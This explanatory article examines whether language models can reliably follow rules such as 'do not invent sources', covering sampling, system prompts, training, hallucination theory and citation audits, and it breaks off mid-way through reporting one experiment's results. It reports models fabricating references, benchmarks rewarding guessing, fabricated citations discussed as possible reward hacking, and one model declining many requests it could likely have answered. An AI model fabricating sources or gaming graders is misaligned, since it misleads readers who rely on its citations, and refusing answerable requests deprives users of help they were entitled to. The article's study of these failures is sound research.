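# Whether language models can be given reliable rules such as "do not invent sources"

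## What giving a language model a rule means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people direct them mostly in ordinary sentences. A user might type "answer in French", and a company building a customer-service bot might write "do not discuss competitors' prices" into its setup. Some of these sentences express a preference, while others state a rule, meaning a requirement that should hold in every output it covers. "Do not invent sources" is a rule because a reader who finds one made-up reference in a legal brief or a medical review has reason to doubt all the others.

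The question is whether and how anyone can give a language model such a rule and have it hold every time. The answer depends on how the model produces text, where in that process the rule acts, and what "every time" requires.

### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, gives the typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. From the sequence so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In the guide's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might receive 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software then selects one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this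 until the model outputs a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Practitioners call the selection step sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives 65.9%, 24.2% and 9.9%. It then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so about one time in three it picks a word other than "cat".

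A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5 the share for "cat" rises to about 86%, and at 2 it falls to about 50% (the paper prints 90% and 46%, which don't match its own formula). A developer can also remove the randomness and always take the most likely token. In principle, identical inputs then give identical outputs, but if the most likely token is wrong, the same error recurs every time.

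All of this works only on the tokens in the model's current input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once; for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Barolo, this is 400,000, of which 272,000 can be input. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, keeping the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know this. An instruction from the start of a very long conversation may therefore no longer be part of the input.

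The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If given an instruction, it may well continue the text as if the instruction were the opening of a document.

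Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these examples. Next, people or other models rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a separate network to predict the rankings. They then use its predictions to train the assistant further, making answers like the high-ranking ones more probable. Both steps adjust the base model's weights. The finished assistant still outputs one token at a time from a probability distribution, but training has changed that distribution.

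However, it would be a mistake to overemphasize the word-by-word loop. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The paper traces false statements to what models learn in training and how developers score them, rather than to the loop.

### A likely reference to a paper that does not exist

Suppose a user asks for evidence on tiredness among nurses, and the model outputs this made-up reference:

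> Lindqvist, M., & Osei, K. (2019). Sleep loss and working memory in night-shift nurses. *Journal of Sleep Research*, 28(4).

When a language model writes a reference, each piece is a sensible continuation of the pieces before it. A reference usually opens with a surname. A second surname follows the ampersand, and a year, probably a recent one, follows the opening bracket. The words of the title follow from the user's question. If the title is about sleep, the *Journal of Sleep Research* is an obvious place for it, and volume 28 goes with 2019. Every token could have had a high probability, but those probabilities don't measure whether the two people named wrote the article. The model doesn't consult a catalogue while it writes unless a developer has connected it to one.

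The same process also produces correct references. When a famous paper appears thousands of times in the training text, always with the same authors and year, the likely continuation is also the correct one. The two differ mostly when the work is obscure.

Real cases look much like the nurses example. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of references that models had fabricated or that a search could not match to any publication. Some paired real journals with titles that appear in no index, some combined surnames from the right field that had never appeared together on a paper, and some had titles that were close to paraphrases of real ones. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, with three different universities and the years 2002,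 2005 and 2007. None of the titles or years was correct.

### Where a rule can act

There are four places at which someone can apply a rule to a system like this, and they differ in what they change.

The most familiar way to give a language model a rule is to write it in the input. A user can put the rule in a message, or the deployer (the company or developer offering the assistant) can put it in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and sets how the model should behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes core system prompts for the company's Claude apps. Every conversation in the apps starts with such a prompt, which encourages, for example, factual and objective discussion of topics. Developers who call the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface do not get that text.

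A language model receives a system prompt as tokens, like the rest of its input. OpenAI's guide to the message format for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, includes an example in which software combines the instruction "Always respond in riddles" and a user's question about the weather in Tokyo into one sequence. Special tokens mark where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the developer or the user, in descending order of priority. OpenAI trained the models on this format, and the priority depends on that training, because nothing in the sequence itself prevents a user's message from overriding a developer's.

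A written instruction therefore changes the sequence from which the model computes its probabilities for one conversation, but leaves the weights unchanged. This can still affect the model's behavior. Anthropic found in its tests that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than with no system prompt. Whether an instruction like "don't hallucinate" has a comparable effect is disputed.

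Developers can instead build the rule into the training signal. During post-training, a grader (a person, a model or a program) scores the outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A grader could mark down every answer that contains an untraceable reference and reward abstention, in which the model declines to cite and says something like "I cannot verify a source for this". This training changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation, even if nobody states the rule. The trained behaviour can still differ from the written rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match it.

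A more direct option is to intervene in the computation. While a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each of its layers (Barolo gives a range from 12 to more than 100) updates that list. The model computes new activations for every text, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is likely to be true. They can also alter the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, or edit chosen weights by hand. Steering and editing change how the model gets from input to probabilities without a rule written in the prompt.

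Finally, a separate program can check the finished text, for example by looking up every reference in a library catalogue and deleting, flagging or sending back the ones it cannot find. The model is just as likely to fabricate references as before; the program only changes what reaches the reader.

Such a check differs from giving the model access to the catalogue. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with a database connection may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic data while it processes the search results. This can happen because the retrieved records are added to the input as text, and the model then writes its own version of them token by token, in the loop described above.

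### What counts as reliable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success across repeated executions of a task, where an agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Consistency alone is a weaker standard, since a model that fabricates a reference on every run is perfectly consistent. A rule is reliable if every output it covers satisfies it, whether requests are repeated or different. The compliance rate is the share of covered outputs that satisfy the rule, and a high rate is a much weaker standard than reliability.

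For example, OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause of its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A grading model scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counted as compliant if the median was 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

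The score also calls for caution because a model could reach 89% by always complying on 89% of the prompts and never on the rest, or by failing about one time in nine on every prompt. A user can learn which rules to rely on only in the first case, because in the second the model sometimes breaks each of them.

Repeated runs can show whether a model succeeds consistently on some tasks or inconsistently on many. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a benmark of 507 business tasks on which each model made 20 attempts per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts, and its estimated rate of succeeding in all twenty attempts at a task was 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, that rate would have been about 0.002%, so it must have solved many tasks almost every time and failed often on the others. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but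 its all-twenty rate was only 17.60%, so its results varied between attempts on most tasks. The benchmark did not test citation rules, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

For citations the arithmetic is as follows. Let p be the probability that a single citation breaks the rule. The probability that it does not is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the probability that n citations are all sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the probability of at least one violation is

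1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 30, a normal length for the reference list of an article, 0.99^30 is about 0.74, which leaves a probability of about 26%. A model that gets 99 citations in 100 right would thus put at least one bad one into roughly every fourth article. Other values give:

| Violations per citation (p) | 10 citations | 30 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
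| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Reducing the risk for a list of 30 citations to 5% would require p to be about 0.17%, or roughly one citation in 600.

The formula assumes independent errors, but real errors probably cluster. A list on an obscure subject may contain several fabrications and a list on a famous one none. Suppose each citation in a list of 30 has a 1% risk of error. If errors always arrive together, so that one list in a hundred is entirely false, the chance of at least one violation in a list is only 1%. If no list ever contains more than one, the chance is 30%. Independent errors give 26%, near the top of that range. The average is 0.3 violations per list whatever the pattern, so clustering would mean fewer lists with violations but more violations in each.

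### Three different faults

All of this supposes that people agree on what a violation is, and "inventing sources" can cover at least three faults.

The clearest case of an invented source is a citation of a work that does not exist, as with the nurses above. Strictly speaking, only this is a fabricated reference. A citation may also point to a real work but get its details wrong, for example by omitting an author, giving the wrong year or using another paper's page numbers. Or the citation may be accurate, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for.

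Researchers draw the line between inaccurate and invented references in different places. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative source matches all of its essential fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year), and it treats minor formatting errors separately. Read strictly, that definition covers a real paper cited with the wrong authors as well as a paper that doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, also classifies author errors as "hallucinated". It found 225 of them among references whose titles it had already matched to real publications, and most omitted one or more authors. Unlike an invented reference, one with missing authors can still lead a reader to the paper.

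*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) uses a finer scheme that labels each field of a reference separately. A "fabricated" value has no traceable source, a "partially correct" one overlaps with the truth (a shortened author list, for example), and a "substituted" one belongs to a different real paper or to another version of the same paper. The "substituted" label helps with diagnosis because it suggests that the system retrieved the wrong record rather than inventing the value.

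A citation that fails to support its claim is the hardest of these faults to detect, because a catalogue search will show that the cited work exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, checked whether the works cited by three models existed and whether they supported the claims. Almost all of them existed, though GLM-5.1 fabricated a number of identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. Of the 4,649 citations to real works, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. That last share was 10.6% when a second model graded the citations. By either count, a model could obey "do not invent sources" and still cite the wrong paper at least one time in ten.

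## Why language models invent sources

Language models can invent references without anyone training them to. Kalai and colleagues describe how hallucinations (plausible falsehoods of any kind) arise in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that gets some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could remove many of these errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses does better than one that abstains. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

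### Why pretraining leaves errors

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can be used to judge validity, because it assigns a probability to every text. They use this to prove that a model that judges badly must also produce errors.

The proof divides a set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The judge's test set is half real text, which the proof assumes contains no errors, and half errors picked at random. The judge accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

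The judge can go wrong by accepting errors. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 5% of all the errors, those errors must make up at least 5% of what the model writes. It can also go wrong by rejecting real text. Suppose the strings it rejects make up 15% of real text. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things actually occur, then about 15% of its own output also consists of strings the judge would reject. Only a small part of that can be valid, because each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer valid strings than errors. Nearly all of the 15% must therefore be errors. They come on top of the 5%, so errors make up at least about 20% of what the model writes. The judge's error rate on its half-and-half test is the average of 5% and 15%, or 10%, and the model's error rate in writing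 is twice that. In general:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small wherever wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of real text that it would accept. Pretraining tends to close this gap. It trains the model to give real text as high a probability as possible, and as long as the two shares differ, the model could do this better just by scaling all its probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

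A model can still avoid all errors, for example by answering every prompt with "I don't know" or by reciting error-free training documents. But such a model has a large δ, because its output does not match the distribution of real text.

### Facts that appear only once

The judge's error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a misspelling that never occurred in its training text, but no pattern connects people with their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary. They treat each one as a question whose single correct answer is picked at random from a list of possible answers, so a language model can learn the answer only by seeing it.

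For arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate from the singleton rate. This is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Many are about Einstein and other famous people, but 20 million are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being a singleton, in which case the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. So one more birthday statement collected from the same kind of text would also have about a 20% chance of being about a new person. This way of estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

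A calibrated base model writes about people roughly as often as real text does, including people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess those birthdays, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be wrong. The theorem guarantees a slightly lower minimum, because it subtracts δ, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the last two terms total about 2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of about 18% before subtracting δ. With only a thousand statements, they would exceed 100%, and the theorem would give no useful minimum.

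The singleton rate is also close to the highest general minimum anyone could prove for the error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper from the same line of work, describes a simple procedure that memorises the training facts and guesses randomly about the rest. The procedure stays calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

As with famous papers, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, Kalai and colleagues note.

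### Why the guessing survives later training

All of this applies to base models. Post-training reduces some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions, and could reward models for declining to answer. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's benchmarks discourage this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

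Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. As a result, a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who select and train models for their benchmark results will therefore end up with models that guess.

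The remedy they propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question, while "I don't know" still scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint prints 2, which does not match its own formula). A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The same 60% chance leads to different choices at other thresholds:

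| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Even the strictest of these thresholds is too lenient for a rule such as "do not invent sources". A model that answers whenever its chance of being right is above 90% may still be wrong in up to one answer in ten. Reducing the risk to the one in 600 needed for a list of 30 references would take a penalty of 599 points for each wrong reference, against one point for a correct one. This would work only if the model could estimate its own chances that precisely.

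None of the ten benchmarks tests references, but the same argument applies to any grader who prefers answers with sources and does not look the sources up. Such a grader rewards an invented reference as much as a real one. How much this contributes is unclear. Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentive as causes without measuring how much each matters. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and reached a verdict of "possibly, but not proven" on incentive.

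### Why references are a hard case

References have a regular form and largely arbitrary content. *GhostCite* (2026), a large-scale analysis of citation validity, notes that citations follow rigid templates, which models can easily copy. A model can learn the template from every reference in its training text, however obscure the work, so its references look equally polished whether or not the works exist.

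A language model has to learn the details of a citation from text that mentions that particular work. You can't work out a paper's third author from its title. Journals and volume numbers do follow patterns, but those patterns don't show whether a paper exists. Identifiers are the most arbitrary details. For example, the number that PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, assigns to an article is unrelated to the article's content.

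Many works also get very few mentions, which is the situation the singleton rate describes. However, the theorem should not be applied to references unchanged. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with birthdays, and a published paper is usually mentioned in more places than a private person's birthday, such as the journal's website, databases and the reference lists of later papers. The singleton argument gives no reason to expect an error about a paper that appears five times in the training text.

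If a model gets such a paper wrong, the more likely cause is another one listed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which is that the model is too weak for the task or has not fitted its data well. The paper gives the example of counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1 had the same facts available, but it spells the word out before answering and gets such counts right.

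Training text also contains few examples of writers admitting they don't know a citation. In their model of arbitrary facts, a base model produces "I don't know" about as often as the training text contains it. People do write "I'm not sure when she was born", but a published reference list has no entry for a paper whose details the author could not remember, so a model trained on such lists has seen almost only complete references there.

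### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested how models fill such a gap. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it, with the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and could not search the web. Topaz and colleagues had already identified 50 of the removed references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real.

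Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave 24,518 usable responses. A program searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the team reviewed every candidate match by hand. Each response fell into one of four classes:

| Outcome | What it means | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and an identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
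| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

Fabrication rates varied widely between models, from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral that produced no verifiable references. Newer models did better, but the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references.

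Claude Opus 4.8's low rate is largely due to abstention. It declined 52.1% of the prompts, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined often (14.9%). Among the models that almost always answered, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 13.0%.

When a model named a real paper, it often got the authors wrong. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the others. This may be because running text usually cites a paper by its first author and "et al.", so the co-authors' names appear less often, but the study did not test this. Models differed widely in how often they got the authors right.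 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. Across all the responses, 14.9% were correct in every field that Topaz and colleagues checked, and the best model, Opus 4.6, reached 54.6%.

A citation can match a real paper in part but have the wrong identifier. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

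Several of the results fit the statistical account. The parts of a reference that follow patterns were mostly right, and the arbitrary parts were often wrong. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest had the lowest share of verifiable references (2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout against 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick), as one would expect if capacity matters as well as data. Copying false references from the training text does not seem to be the main cause. For passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, the models' titles bore little resemblance to the original fabrication, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. However, the study compared finished models with different training data and settings, so it cannot isolate any of these causes. A few real but unindexed works may also have been counted as fabricated.

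Another audit, Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), had similar results. Naser searched three databases for 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, mostly small and mid-sized ones. By the strict standard for a match, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That standard is probably too strict, because 58.3% of the citations that failed it were near matches, and when Naser had another model look up 75 near matches on the web, 71 turned out to be real. If near matches count as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Many of the citations counted as hallucinated under the strict standard therefore pointed to existing papers but got details wrong.

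Newer models were not always better in this audit. On the strict standard, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. On the looser standard, the rates moved in the same directions but by less.

Naser's results also suggest that models do worse on subjects whose literature appears less often in their training text. The rate was 26.6% for topics in language technology and AI, which researchers discuss widely on the open web, and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. The confirmed citations were mostly to famous works. Depending on the model, the median confirmed paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

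Repeating prompts separated real references from invented ones quite well. Naser ran each prompt three times per model. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, while those it gave in at least two runs matched 88.9% of the time. Guessing should produce this pattern, because if no title is much more probable than the others, a model will give a different one in each run. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked for Kalai's birthday three times.

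In Naser's study, every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both figures are above the 41.7% rate for all citations, which would be impossible if all the citations came from these two kinds of request. Naser does not give the denominators, but the two figures probably cover only references that models gave from memory, while the total also includes papers they picked from lists in the prompt. The direction of the difference is credible, because recent papers have had less time to collect mentions, but the two percentages are not comparable with the rates for individual models.

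The audit also found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the model not to cite papers, authors or references. This shows that models follow an instruction not to cite. Naser concludes from it that requesting citations causes the fabrication, but the result doesn't show what models do when the prompt doesn't mention citations.

The prompts that did ask for references also told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, and the models often broke this instruction. The prompts also required at least eight papers, which may have led the models to fill the list. Even without that requirement, the instruction differs from a ban on citing, which a model can obey just by leaving references out. To cite only existing papers, a model has to know which ones exist.

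### Whether errors are inevitable

One objection to the statistical account concerns the earlier version of the theorem, which assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute this for science, where existing results make some untested claims more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models that had seen more facts exactly once also found more correct answers that were not in their training data. So some statements beyond the training data are correct, and in fields with a lot of structure the theorem overstates the problem. The objection matters less for references because, although the existing literature makes some invented titles more plausible than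 others, hardly any plausible title belongs to an actual paper.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes err from the stronger claim that it errs about as often as unseen facts occur. Without an extra assumption about how probability is spread over facts, the guarantee becomes empty once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to use the theorem to predict error rates from the singleton rate, the share of facts seen once, but the formula's coefficients varied significantly with the model's type and size and with the data. The singleton rate therefore helps explain why base models make such errors, but it cannot be used to predict how many references a particular model will invent.

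The most important objection is that a model able to abstain need not err at all. Kalai and colleagues agree, and describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up in a question-and-answer database or compute with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because the theorem depends on calibration and developers need not preserve calibration in post-training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* supports this with experiments in which deliberately miscalibrating a model towards facts it had learned well reduced its errors.

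This reply answers the objection that the theory makes errors unavoidable, but it leaves open how much a model has to give up to avoid them. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. An assistant that abstains avoids some errors but also leaves out some valid answers. Developers can train models to abstain, and a model's activations carry some information about whether it knows an answer, but neither removes this tradeoff.

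The results from Topaz and colleagues give an idea of how much a model loses by refusing more often. Claude Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses and fabricated one in 10.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper in roughly 85% and fabricated one in 13.0%. Suppose a reference to a real paper earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a fabricated reference loses a fixed number of points. Opus 4.8 then scores higher than Sonnet 4.5 only if each fabrication loses more than about 17 points. With a penalty that high, both models score far below zero, and a model that refused every request would beat them both. Many of Opus 4.8's refusals must have been for references that it, or at least Sonnet 4.5, could have got right, so it avoided few fabrications for the number of requests it declined.

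## What telling a model "do not invent sources" changes

Topaz and colleagues gave all 26 models the same prompts, so Claude Opus 4.8's many refusals came from how Anthropic trained it. Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can write "do not invent sources" in the prompt. The clearest effect of such instructions is that models cite less. There is weaker evidence that the citations they still give are more often real.

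### How the instruction acts

Because an instruction becomes part of the model's input, it changes which continuations are likely. Take the request for evidence on tiredness among nurses. Suppose that without the instruction a model opens its answer with a reference 95% of the time and with an admission that it has none 5% of the time. With the instruction in the input, the figures might be 70% and 30%. (These numbers are made up.)

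The instruction has this effect mainly because of post-training. Many of the training examples pair an instruction with an answer that follows it, which makes the model more likely to follow similar instructions. Base models lack this training, and in Naboulsi's experiments most of them almost stopped citing when prompted for at least two academic citations.

An instruction can make a token less probable but not impossible, because the conversion from scores to probabilities never gives exactly zero. Always taking the most likely token doesn't solve the problem, since the most likely continuation after the instruction may still be the start of a reference.

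The instruction's effect also depends on how much of the answer the model has already written. At the start, the model can still either give a reference or admit that it doesn't know one. After it has written "Lindqvist, M., &", nearly every likely continuation is another surname, and the instruction contains no information about which surname is correct.

Telling a model "do not invent sources" could make it cite less or cite more accurately. Suppose a model normally gives ten references, of which four are invented. If the instruction reduces this to five references with two invented, the model cites less, but each reference is still 40% likely to be false. If the model instead gives only the six real references, the instruction has done what the user wanted. The number of invented references per answer would fall in both cases, so that count alone isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

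### The dispute over "don't hallucinate"

In a short GitHub note, *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (yoavg, 2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote that giving a model this instruction had first struck him as silly, but argued that it could work. In his view, a model needs two things to follow any instruction. It must be able to do the task, which here means that something in its computation differs between recalling a fact and improvising one, and that this difference can influence the output. There must also be a link between the words of the instruction and that difference.

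Goldberg thought that if a model could tell when it was making things up, developers could easily train it to use that ability when instructed. They could include "don't hallucinate" in some training prompts and reward answers that avoided made-up facts, and he thought makers of recent commercial models had probably done so. As evidence for the ability, he cited studies in which researchers used probes on a model's activations to detect whether a statement was false or a question had no answer. He argued that if a separate classifier can detect the difference, training should be able to make the model use it.

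He also suggested a simpler mechanism, in which training makes the model concentrate its probability on the most likely tokens when the instruction is present. That would prevent mistakes caused by random sampling, but only if the model already gives the correct answer the highest probability.

MostAwesomeDude, a commenter on the note, objected that symbols can describe many possible worlds, and that a system that only manipulates symbols cannot tell which of those worlds is real. On this view, asking a text predictor to make fewer things up is misguided, because rearranging text does not give it access to the facts.

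The instruction may not require the model to check a reference against the world, which the objection rightly says it cannot do. It would be enough for the model to treat references that its training text supports well differently from those it is piecing together. Naser's repeated prompts suggest that models' outputs reflect this difference to some degree, since references that recurred between runs were real far more often than those that appeared once. The objection still holds for a false reference that many documents in the training text repeat.

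Other commenters gave practical impressions without measurements. One, who builds applications on language models, said the instruction helps "up to a point" and helps more with larger models. Another warned that using the word "hallucinate" might produce more hallucination.

Incentives may also weaken such a rule. If developers' tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, an instruction in the prompt has to overcome a tendency that training has built in. Naboulsi tested a version of this idea for citations, in which graders reward answers for having sources without checking them. Naboulsi calls this reward hacking, or scoring well on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) while doing worse on the goal itself.

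These positions lead to different predictions. If Goldberg is right, a post-trained model told not to invent sources should drop mostly invented references and keep mostly real ones. If a text predictor cannot apply the instruction, it may give more or fewer references, but the same share should be invented. If incentives matter most, the warning should have little effect, while a request for sources should produce many invented ones, especially after post-training.

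### Nine hundred questions and four prompts

Naboulsi's study is the most useful test of these predictions. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in May 2026, before running any model, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions have well-known works to cite, 100 concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are unanswerable because they ask about a work that does not exist. To confirm this, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any question whose invented title was close to a real one.

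The main experiments used twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from three sets of openly available models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each set contained a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release. Researchers cannot compare these stages in most commercial models because the companies don't publish the base versions.

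Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with permission to abstain, which told the model to say so plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation";
- the question with a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs and no mention of sources.

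The permission to abstain is the closest of these to "do not invent sources", although it is a milder sentence than a ban.

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked these up in five databases, and a language model with web search then examined those the databases had not confirmed. Naboulsi checked 20 of the confirmed citations by hand and found that 8 were invented, so the language model re-examined 6,852 confirmed citations. Naboulsi reported the results with and without this correction.

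On a hand-labelled sample, the checking caught 78% of the invented citations, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged as invented were real. Naboulsi labelled the sample alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have disagreed. The differences between prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

### Asking for citations

Asking post-trained checkpoints for two citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Without the correction, the estimated share rose from 31.7% to 57.2%. These estimates come from a statistical model that averages over the fields and types of question. The raw shares were 39.5% and 68.9%.

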